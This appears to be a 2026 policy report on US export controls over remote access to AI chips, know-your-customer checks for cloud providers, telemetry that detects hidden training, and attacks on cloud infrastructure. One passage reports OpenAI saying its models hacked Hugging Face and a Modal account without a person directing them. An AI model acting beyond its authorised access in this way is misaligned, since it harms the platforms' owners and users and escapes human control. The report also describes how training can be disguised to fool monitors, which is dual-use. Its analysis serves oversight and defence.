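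Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over the former Nvidia chief executive's ties to Megaspeed. Since The Information described the rule as long awaited, the scandal probably affected its timing more than its basic idea.

### Whether earlier rentals were legal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also makes claims about the legality of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable". They relate to an older licence requirement for chips "for" companies with headquarters in China, which BIS (2026) told exporters in May 2026 was still in force. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* traces the requirement to November 2023, before the diffusion framework.

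Much may depend on the meaning of "for". If a Malaysian operator ordered racks only after ByteDance had signed a lease, BIS could argue that the chips were for ByteDance and had always needed a licence. The operator could reply that it owned and ran the chips, and that BIS had treated cloud computing as outside export law since 2009. Wiley supports the operator's position, stating that American export controls did not bar this kind of remote access before November. The operator's argument seems stronger, because BIS knew about offshore rentals for years and asked for comments on how to regulate them.

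The May guidance let data centres keep using, until further notice, chips that might have arrived without a required licence. That makes sudden shutdowns unlikely but does not rule out penalties for past exports. An operator that applies for a licence by February may have to tell BIS about its Chinese customers, which could give BIS evidence against the operator or its suppliers.

### Enforcement

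A breach of this rule is harder to detect than smuggling. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials who inspected a Megaspeed subsidiary found unused server racks without their chips. In a data centre that breaks the remote-access rule, all the chips may be present and working. An inspector would need to check contracts, payments and who owns each customer, and perhaps records of what the machines were running.

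In August 2026, BIS was still working out which countries hosted Chinese rentals. Its press release on the rule mentions no extra staff or money for enforcement. Exporters will have to do much of the checking, and Nvidia in particular has a strong incentive to be careful after the Megaspeed scandal. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under American export law. The threats could sway governments that want American trade, but only if BIS can find out what is happening in their data centres.

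Gary Wojtaszek, a director of both GDS and DayOne, told Asia Times before the rule appeared that Chinese companies would get round such controls by finding computing elsewhere. He has a commercial interest in the matter, and a large training cluster is harder to move than he implies, but he may well be right about small rentals and inference. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

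### Reactions in the host countries

None of the four Southeast Asian governments rejected the rule outright. Singapore said in a statement to journalists that it does not condone companies using their links with the country to evade foreign laws, and it began talks with Washington about the rule's details. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, later called American claims of excess capacity there "misguided and wrong", according to a headline in The Straits Times. A Thai vice-minister said that Thailand did not want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule might affect investment.

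Malaysia has the most to lose, with nearly $100 billion invested in its data centres since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply, and he asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how the rule treats services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). He was waiting for official notice before informing the country's 117 approved data-centre projects (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls on 19 November for more guidance and support for companies.

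On 1 December, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted American conditions on American companies but refused any that would stop Chinese or other foreign firms from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

Anwar spoke of chips that American companies produce in Malaysia and may export only to the United States, whereas the November rule concerns chips that data centres import. His remarks therefore leave it unclear whether Malaysia would help Washington stop a Malaysian operator from serving ByteDance. For now, Malaysia can welcome Chinese investment while its data centres apply for American licences. The two would conflict if BIS refused most of those licences and then asked Malaysia to help enforce the refusals.

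Operators have been cautious. Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, stressed to reporters that the rule was still interim.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the defence bill

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it was not yet law when BIS issued its rule. According to Asia Times, the bill would amend the 2018 export control law to give the government explicit power over foreign adversaries' use of American technology through cloud services. BIS would still have to decide which customers to restrict and how much computing they could use.

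The main advantage over the November rule is that this power would not depend on moving a chip or changing its use. BIS could apply it directly to a lease that began in 2024, without threatening to withhold future shipments. It could also restrict Chinese customers of data centres in Texas. An operator could no longer argue in court that opening an account for a new customer is not a "transfer", a point on which the present rule may be vulnerable. The drawback for cloud companies is that BIS could later extend the controls to much smaller rentals or to finished models without the legal obstacles it faces now.

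Congress has put three other measures on chip exports to China into the annual defence bill, according to Techkoll. The House had not voted on the bill by 9 December. One of the measures is the Chip Security Act, whose location checks could not identify who is using a chip remotely. Faisal reports that Congress is also moving to ban sales of Blackwell chips to China. If Congress bans sales without also banning rentals, BIS could still license a Chinese company to rent Blackwell chips in Johor, even though no one could legally sell it those chips in China.

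## Identifying cloud customers and what they run

The November 2026 rule works only if data-centre operators know who their large customers are and who owns them. Banks have had a similar duty for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to identify clients, keep records and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023) explained in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* how the US government could apply the same method to cloud companies. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese access, arguing that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported one.

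### What a provider would have to ask

Egan and Heim's scheme sets a threshold for computing use, so most customers would never notice the scheme. They measure use in total operations, and in 2023 they suggested an initial threshold of roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The provider would add up each customer's use from its billing records, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.

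A customer above the threshold would have to supply its legal name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and a list of directors. It would also have to name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and give their nationalities and identity numbers. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing was for, and monitor whether later use matched the stated purpose. It would keep records of the customers it had served or refused, and report those that matched a risk profile set by the government. Warning signs could include unclear funding or large flows of data to a country of concern. The government could order the provider to suspend a customer that broke the rules.

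Companies already give their banks most of the information needed to identify them. A customer's stated purpose for using the cloud is much harder to check, because cloud providers promise not to look at their customers' code and data.

### The American proposal of January 2024

The US government came closest to such a scheme with the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, in January 2021. It required Commerce to make infrastructure providers verify their foreign customers, in order to counter foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move on. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added a duty to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

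The proposal covered services that let customers run software they choose on physical or virtual machines. Providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses to tell who was foreign. They would have had to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. The rule now in force depends instead on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Under the proposal, each provider could have chosen its own methods, but would have had to set out what it would do about customers it could not verify, including when it would refuse or close an account.

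The proposed identity checks had no threshold, unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, so they would have applied to a foreigner renting one small server as well as to ByteDance. They would also have missed most of the offshore rentals. The proposal bound American providers and, through them, foreign companies that resold their services. It did not cover foreign operators with their own chips, and Commerce did not count an American company's foreign subsidiary as an American provider. The checks would therefore have missed INF Tech's rental from Indosat and ByteDance's planned cluster at Aolani. Even where the checks applied, a Chinese company that gave its true name could have kept renting unless Commerce used a separate power to restrict accounts linked to cyberattacks.

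The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal. Its best evidence was a 2023 report in which a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications concluded that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse of American infrastructure. That conclusion concerned cyberattacks, which require only a few cheap servers and a false name. Someone who wants 10,000 linked AI chips has to negotiate a contract worth many millions of dollars, and would find it much harder to hide their identity.

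AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025. No final rule appears to have followed by December 2026. The duty to report training runs lost its legal basis when President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 (date from Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The identity checks were based on the 2021 order, so Commerce could revive them separately as long as that order stands. BIS introduced a KYC form in January 2025, but in a rule about companies that fabricate and package chips, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*.

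Later proposals have moved towards Egan and Heim's narrower approach. In May 2026 Tan suggested strict identity checks for organisations on the Entity List and their affiliates, and audits of any customer that rents more than a certain amount of compute.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for providers. Besides identifying customers and keeping records, they would secure their data centres, verify what customers said about their work and cut off those who broke the rules. The scheme would cover both American and foreign customers, but only those working at the scale of the most advanced models. It depends on how much providers can learn about a customer's work from the outside.

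| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | yes, for billing | hardly |
| Power draw and network traffic of the cluster | yes, for maintenance | yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Load on each chip's processor and memory | some do | yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | no | not applicable |

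The size of an order alone can indicate training, since few customers need tens of thousands of linked chips for anything else. Training also keeps the chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between servers and little external traffic, while the load from inference varies with user requests. Numerical precision is a less reliable sign because developers now train with low-precision numbers too, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out.

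Training and inference draw power differently because chips in a training run calculate at the same moment and then wait for one another. According to an earlier study described in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), these simultaneous peaks leave a data centre with only about 3% spare power capacity for more servers. Inference leaves about 21%, since servers answering different users seldom peak together.

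Heim and colleagues proposed that large customers declare what they are running and that the provider compare the declaration with these patterns. If they did not match, the provider would ask questions before reporting anyone. Interviews with six cloud companies indicated that many already collect the data needed for this comparison, because they use it to improve their services.

### How well the patterns reveal training

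In 2024 the evidence for such a comparison came mostly from small academic clusters, where nobody was trying to hide anything. Three studies from 2026 go further. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that every modern Nvidia data-centre chip provides, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. Kimpson, Baker and Graham, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre.

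| Study | Test conditions | Result without disguise | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, at most eight chips together | 98.2% of samples classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings from one H200, models of 4 to 21 billion parameters | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an added rule |
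| Kimpson and colleagues | simulated power readings, five minutes each | at least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | at least 87% detected over a full day |

The methods work because training has steps that inference lacks. Calculating the corrections to the model's weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the batch through the model, and power drops briefly during the weight update, which is limited by memory. In Kimpson and colleagues' model of a whole site, power rises and falls about once a second as the site alternates between calculating and exchanging results.

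None of these tests resembles a commercial cloud with 10,000 chips in one training run. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that each training sample contained at least one complete weight update, but a five-second sample of a very large run might not. In the simulation, the main job has 90% of the site's peak computing power. A run that used a tenth of a busy data centre would be harder to detect, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause a false detection.

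Small error rates are also a problem when hidden training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flags 3.06% of samples that are not training. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, ten of which are undeclared training runs, and the same error rates apply to whole jobs. The classifier would probably flag all ten, but it would also flag about 306 jobs that are not training. A provider can avoid most of these false alarms by checking only its largest customers and observing a job for a day before drawing conclusions.

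Disguising a training run slows it down or requires more computing. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69%. The method that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' meter did not slow the chips, but in small experiments the model needed 93 to 267% more computing to learn as much. If that held at full scale, a developer whose model needed 15,000 chips would have to rent between 29,000 and 55,000 to hide the training and still finish on time, and the extra chips would themselves attract attention.

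A customer that rents bare machines controls the operating system and could send the provider false chip readings, so the provider's own power and network meters are safer to rely on. If the provider itself is breaking the rules, as a Malaysian company secretly serving ByteDance would be, a regulator needs meters that the provider can't alter.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind could not always show whether the November 2026 rule applies, because the rule exempts recommendation systems and these methods detect training of any kind. They could also miss part of a training run in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems, because the chips producing those attempts would appear to be running ordinary inference.

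### Estimating training compute from the bill

A provider can estimate the size of a training run much more easily than its purpose. The calculation is

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of use × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. The customer's contract and bill give the other three values.

Take 15,000 B200s, the number in Tencent's reported deal with a Japanese provider, and suppose that a customer uses them for 90 days. Each performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, the total is

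15,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 7.776 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁶

This is just above 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's order required developers to report a training run. The customer would reach half of that after 43 days and 80% after 69 days, so the provider would have time to ask questions.

The result depends heavily on values that do not appear on the bill:

| Utilisation | Total at 16-bit precision | Total at 8-bit precision |
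|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.79 × 10²⁶ | 1.57 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 2.10 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 1.31 × 10²⁶ | 2.62 × 10²⁶ |

Readings from the chips or their power supply can narrow the range, but the total also includes experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model takes two to four times as much compute as the final training run. In the 16-bit example at 40%, the final run would then be 0.26 to 0.52 × 10²⁶. A bill is therefore better evidence that a customer can't have trained a very large model than that it has.

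Published estimates can also be far from correct. Heim and colleagues write that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the H100's 16-bit speed, those chips would perform nearly 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so about 38,000 would be enough. Biden's order also required the owners of very large clusters to declare them, but only above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 101,000 H100s. The owner of a cluster little more than a third that size could therefore have trained a reportable model in three months without having to declare the cluster.

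### Resellers, nominee owners and divided work

A provider may know only the company that signed the contract. If that company resells the capacity, the real user can be two or three contracts away. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers require their foreign resellers to check customers' identities, and stop supplying any reseller that did not report large training runs. This would have given providers a reason to choose resellers carefully, but they would still have had to rely on what the resellers reported.

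Shell companies, and nominees who hold shares on someone else's behalf, can hide the owner from everyone in the chain. Registers of beneficial owners help only if the entries are true. Egan and Heim therefore suggest adding government investigations and spot checks, which are feasible because so few customers buy computing on this scale. They also suggest rewarding employees who report violations. Heim and colleagues would borrow the deeper checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the owners.

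A customer can also divide its work among several providers so that each sees only a small part. Bank clients similarly split up their cash transactions when American law made banks report those above $10,000. Splitting one large training run between sites creates constant traffic that providers could see, so it is easier to train at one provider for a month and then continue at another. Heim and colleagues would therefore have providers record how fast a customer computes as well as how much computing it has done in total, because renting 15,000 B200 chips for even a few weeks is unusual.

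Providers could catch more of this by comparing customer lists. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two providers find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. It would catch a customer that used the same name with both, but not one that used two unconnected shell companies. Competitors that share information about customers also risk breaking antitrust law, so Egan and Heim want the government to say in advance what is allowed. Fine-tuning and inference would remain difficult to police, since both can run on small, separate clusters.

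### Privacy, cost and customers lost abroad

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's privacy objection to the 2024 proposal was well founded. The coalition thought the definition of infrastructure was vague enough to include blogging platforms and cloud storage. A provider can't be sure that a customer is American without checking, so in practice it might have had to verify everyone. A high threshold would avoid most of the privacy problem because it would apply to few companies and almost no private individuals.

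Monitoring what customers run raises a different privacy problem, because detailed measurements can expose the content of the work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and even text that users had typed. A regulator that put fast probes on every chip would create a target for spies. Chip-hours and readings from a slow power meter reveal little about the content. Confidential computing, which hides the customer's data from the provider, would still leave the bill and the site's power draw visible.

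Commerce estimated that an identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition compared this with a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each review. Banks' reviews are probably more thorough than most of the checks Commerce had in mind. But even $39 is a lot to spend on a customer who pays $5 a month, and most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized companies. The cost is trivial for AI clusters, because even the smallest rental of Blackwell chips above the November rule's limit involves about $14 million of hardware, and a $4,500 review would equal 0.03% of that.

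The coalition also warned that checks would drive customers to foreign providers. Egan and Heim accept that this could happen if the United States acted alone, and they want an international body to set common standards, as one does for banks. The risk is real for ordinary hosting, which customers can buy in almost any country. It is smaller for large AI clusters because the November rule also applies to American chips in foreign data centres. A Chinese company can't escape the rule by moving from Oracle to Nscale, though the company might find an operator that asks fewer questions.

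How many operators do so will depend on enforcement. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid being reported. BIS would have to supervise data centres in many countries, and Tan cites US Government Accountability Office findings that BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware controls.

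## How cloud infrastructure is attacked

Besides checking who its customers are, a cloud provider has to keep intruders out of their accounts and machines. Model weights are the most valuable thing an intruder could take from an AI cloud, because whoever copies them has the finished model without paying for the training. The files are small enough that a thief could send even a trillion weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a few hours. An intruder could also steal training data, which can include private documents, or code, which may show a competitor how a company builds its models.

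Criminals more often want computing time, which they can use or resell at the victim's expense. A hostile government might prefer to interrupt a rival's training run, or to alter a model without its owner noticing. In the best-documented attacks, intruders usually got in through login systems, ordinary software, suppliers or a customer's stolen password, and rarely through the AI chips.

### A stolen signing key

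When a cloud customer logs in, an identity system issues a token that other services accept in place of a password. The identity system signs each token with a secret key, and the other services check only that the signature is genuine. Anyone who steals the key can make valid tokens in other people's names.

In May 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese state, broke into email accounts hosted by Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official American investigation, found that the group had forged authentication tokens with a key that Microsoft created in 2016. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US ambassador to China and Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, whose department writes the chip export controls. The intruders could read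 some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The theft of the key would have done much less damage without several other failures at Microsoft:

| Failure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Microsoft meant to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off | The key still worked seven years after its creation |
| Microsoft stopped replacing keys for consumer accounts in 2021, after a replacement led to a major outage | A stolen key stayed useful indefinitely |
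| No automatic alert warned staff about old keys | The responsible teams got no reminder |
| The business email service accepted keys meant for consumer accounts | The key opened government mailboxes too |
| A log of who had read which messages cost extra | Customers on cheaper plans could not look for intruders |

The State Department had paid for that log and written its own alarm for unusual access, so it noticed the break-in before Microsoft did. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or taken over someone's device, and it took ten days to discover the forged tokens. Microsoft had shut the group out by the end of June, but the group almost immediately began sending deceptive emails to try to get back in.

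Microsoft considered 46 explanations for the theft of the key, from a dishonest insider to a quantum computer, and had confirmed none of them by March 2024. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when it fails. The company soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the statement for six months. It also suspects a link to a 2021 intrusion, when the same group entered its network through the compromised device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had just bought, but it has no specific evidence of one. Nobody has ruled out that the group took other keys.

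The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other large providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. The board wanted all cloud companies to include basic security logs at no extra charge, and suggested that Microsoft put off new features until it had made substantial improvements. Microsoft had launched a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the board was still investigating. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen the company make a significant effort to improve, though he was a member of the board and was writing only weeks after it finished its review.

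The stolen key opened email accounts, and the investigation did not report any access to AI models. But AI clusters also depend on identity systems. An intruder who forged an administrator's token might copy model weights while appearing to be staff. Encrypting the disks would not help if the system decrypted files for anyone whose token it accepted.

### Tenants on the same machine

Cloud providers often divide one machine among several tenants. One cheap way is to use containers, packages that hold a program and the files it needs. The containers on a machine share its operating system, but each should have access only to its own files. To use an Nvidia chip, a container relies on a program outside it, the Nvidia Container Toolkit, part of which runs with full control over the machine.

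In 2025 researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found that this privileged part accepted settings from the tenant's own container. As Wiz explains in *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious tenant could use this to take over the host and then steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on it. On a server with eight H100s, each divided among seven tenants, that could be 55 other customers. The flaw had a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

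Wiz reported the flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published its security bulletin 59 days later. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Nvidia's warning that a successful attack might lead to data tampering and the disclosure of information. On 18 July, the day after Wiz published its findings, the US cyber agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the flaw's official record, which MITRE hosts. No theft using the flaw is known so far, though an entry from that date cannot rule out later attacks on operators who were slow to update.

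Wiz sells protection against such flaws, so it has a commercial reason to stress them. Still, it had found a similar one in the same toolkit a year earlier, and had shown that comparable weaknesses gave access to customer data at two cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. It advises providers to add a stronger barrier than containers, such as a virtual machine for each customer, so that an intruder who broke out of a container would control only their own virtual machine. The flaw was most dangerous in managed AI services that run many customers' containers on shared machines. It was less dangerous for a developer that rents whole servers for a training run, because no other customers use those servers.

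Programs that share a graphics chip can also sometimes read or change each other's data. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits described LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some graphics chips from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. The chips did not clear a small working memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left there. On an AMD card, the researchers reconstructed another user's conversation with a language model. Nvidia's chips did not have this flaw, but in 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that a program could change another program's data in the memory of an Nvidia workstation card. Changing a single bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to almost zero. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which repairs single changed bits.

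Both attacks took place in a laboratory. They require the attacker to share a chip with the victim, so they are a bigger concern for small customers that rent part of a chip than for a leading developer with thousands of chips to itself.

Public supercomputers have a related problem because many researchers log in to the same system and run their own programs. In May 2026, staff at Penn State learned of an exploit called Dirty Frag, which used parts of the operating system's kernel that their cluster did not normally load. Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-05-07* (2026) reports that staff disabled those parts without restarting the machines or interrupting anyone's work. The advisory does not mention a break-in.

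### Engineers who maintain the cloud

The people who maintain a cloud's machines can reach them without breaking in. In 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. These systems held some of the most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations.

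The department requires people who handle such data to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft has a global workforce, so it relied on "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who acted as intermediaries between foreign engineers and the system. The engineer described the task and sent the commands, and the escort pasted them in. At one contractor, about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month. The contractor advertised one such job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, with technical skills desirable but not essential. One escort told the reporters, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

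Federal guidelines for maintenance in government offices already called for technically qualified escorts. But the Microsoft manager who negotiated with officials told ProPublica that hiring Americans to do the engineering itself would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. Microsoft said that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data and that their requests went through an internal review. A former engineer who helped build the system conceded that an escort would not recognise a harmful script with an innocent name, although he thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

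There is no public evidence that any of the engineers spied or did damage. The risk came from their access to detailed information about the federal cloud, combined with Chinese laws that make it hard to refuse a request from the security services. A log of the commands might reveal an attack afterwards, but an escort who did not understand a harmful command was unlikely to stop it.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on the Defense Department's cloud in July 2025. The company said it had told the government about the escorts, but the security plan ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or Microsoft's operations in China. ProPublica reported that in August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation.

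Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER" have access to his department's systems (ProPublica). The rules the department issued in September were less strict. They allow staff from "non-adversarial countries" if their escorts understand the technology, and they require providers to log the commands and the engineer's country of origin (ProPublica). In December a ban on access by people based in China and other adversarial countries became law (ProPublica).

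The law covers only the Pentagon's cloud systems. An AI developer that rents from a commercial provider has to negotiate in its contract who may maintain the machines, and small customers have little bargaining power.

### Break-ins through a supplier

Cloud companies rent from other cloud companies, so a break-in at one can expose the customers of another. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a criminal group first stole billing information and credentials that let programs use one another's services. On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. They reached those machines the next day, ran their own program and gained access to internal data, invoices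 and datasets.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, was one of the affected customers and had used Fireworks to run open models. It disconnected its systems when it learned of the breach on 2 November. Four days later, a month after discovering the first breach, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have seen customer data. If the data leaked in the second breach, the problem began at a provider that Notion's users had probably never heard of and whose security they could not check.

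A smaller incident of this kind affected users of OpenAI's API and a limited number of ChatGPT users in November 2025. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) attributes it to a breach at Mixpanel, an outside company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website.

### Hijacked accounts

An AI service's customers usually access it with an API key, a long password that their programs send with each request. A thief with the key can use the models while the victim pays. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) calls this LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Mining runs up a bill gradually, but a hijacked AI account can run up a large one within hours. Google's investigators saw charges above $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before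 anyone cut off the thieves.

Assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour, $100,000 would rent about 1,400 of them for a day. That is nearly twice the number a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese customers without a licence under the November 2026 rule. The hijackers probably used fewer than 1,400, because the price of a model's answers also includes the developer's margin.

Cloud attackers have become more specialised. According to Greig, some groups now only break in and pass the access to others that resell it. Google describes them as financially motivated and based in several regions of the world.

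A hijacked account also gets around know-your-customer checks, because the provider sees only heavier use by a company it has already verified. Someone in China who buys resold access could use an American model without appearing as a customer. Hijacked accounts are much less useful for training a frontier model, because that takes thousands of linked chips for weeks and the victim would notice the bill long before the training finished.

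Stolen access also supports further attacks. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers connect a model to software that security teams designed to test their own defences. They get the model cheaply by running an open one or buying access from an illegal API reseller. These tools can find in minutes a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years, and a stolen key can then provide access for the next attacker.

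The NCSC did not say how many attackers used resold access, so its contribution to the rise is unknown. Attackers could still use open models if the resellers were shut down. The agency also stressed that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, that the tools are currently easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

In May 2020 intruders also used researchers' stolen logins to break into public supercomputers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, and several centres closed their systems to users while they investigated. The intruders had tried to mine cryptocurrency on some of the systems. Such centres are hard to protect because their users log in from many universities with different security standards.

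### Whether anyone has stolen weights

At least two developers have lost control of a model's weights because someone with permission to use the model passed them on, without breaking into a data centre. In March 2023 Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on a public forum, a week after Meta had begun sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of an older model, the French company's chief executive confirmed.

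As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of hackers breaking into a laboratory or cloud and copying the weights of a leading closed model. The Fireworks breaches may have come close. Greig reports that the intruders reached datasets and "other AI-related data", which could include weights, but does not mention weights specifically. Stealing the open models that Fireworks runs would be pointless, since anyone can download them, but versions that customers had adapted with their own data would be worth more.

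Tampering is a greater risk than theft for a site that distributes open models. Hugging Face, the best-known such site, had an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had altered the public models. If the intruder had altered one, everyone who downloaded it afterwards would have received the altered copy.

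OpenAI said that its own AI models had hacked Hugging Face without a person directing them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the same models had already got into a customer's account on Modal, a cloud platform. Cloud operators therefore have to consider attacks by AI agents that no hostile group has sent.

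The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed, and a company that discovers one may keep quiet. Microsoft could not work out how it had lost a signing key even after months of investigation. But a Chinese model that resembles an American one is not proof of a break-in, because developers can imitate a model by training their own on its answers.

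### A few large providers

Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and several of them also store email and documents for governments. Their size helps them defend these systems. A large provider can employ specialists that a start-up could not afford, and it can fix a flaw on all its machines without waiting for thousands of customers to do so. But one mistake can affect all those customers at once. The key stolen from Microsoft, combined with the flaw in its email service, gave access to essentially any business mailbox the service hosted.

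Suppose 100 companies run their own systems, and each has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. On average, five are breached each year. If all 100 move to a cloud provider with a 1% annual chance of a breach that exposes everyone, the average falls to one company a year, but about once a century all 100 are exposed together. Each company is safer after the move. A government may still prefer that the companies run their own systems if they include its weapons makers and leading AI laboratories, because a rival that breached the shared provider could copy all their data in a single operation.

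These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the large providers can estimate the real ones well. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud companies do not always disclose flaws in their own systems when customers don't need to act, so customers cannot easily compare providers. Its criticism of Microsoft also shows that even a very large provider can lack protections its competitors have.

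Using several providers limits the damage from a stolen key at one of them. But each extra copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves, and another group of engineers has access to it. Using several providers also does not protect against flaws in software they share. According to Wiz, managed AI services at all the major clouds relied on the Nvidia toolkit, so a developer that moved its containers between clouds could have faced the same flaw.

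## How AI data centres are secured

Operators of AI data centres use several separate defences, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces the others. Attackers can range from a person with a few hours and a stolen password to an intelligence agency that is paying a technician at the site.

| Defence | How it works | Attacker it stops best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Staff get only the permissions they need, and copying weights takes two people's approval | An outsider with a stolen password | Insiders who work together |
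| Tenant isolation | Each customer gets its own virtual machine or whole servers | Another customer | The provider's own staff |
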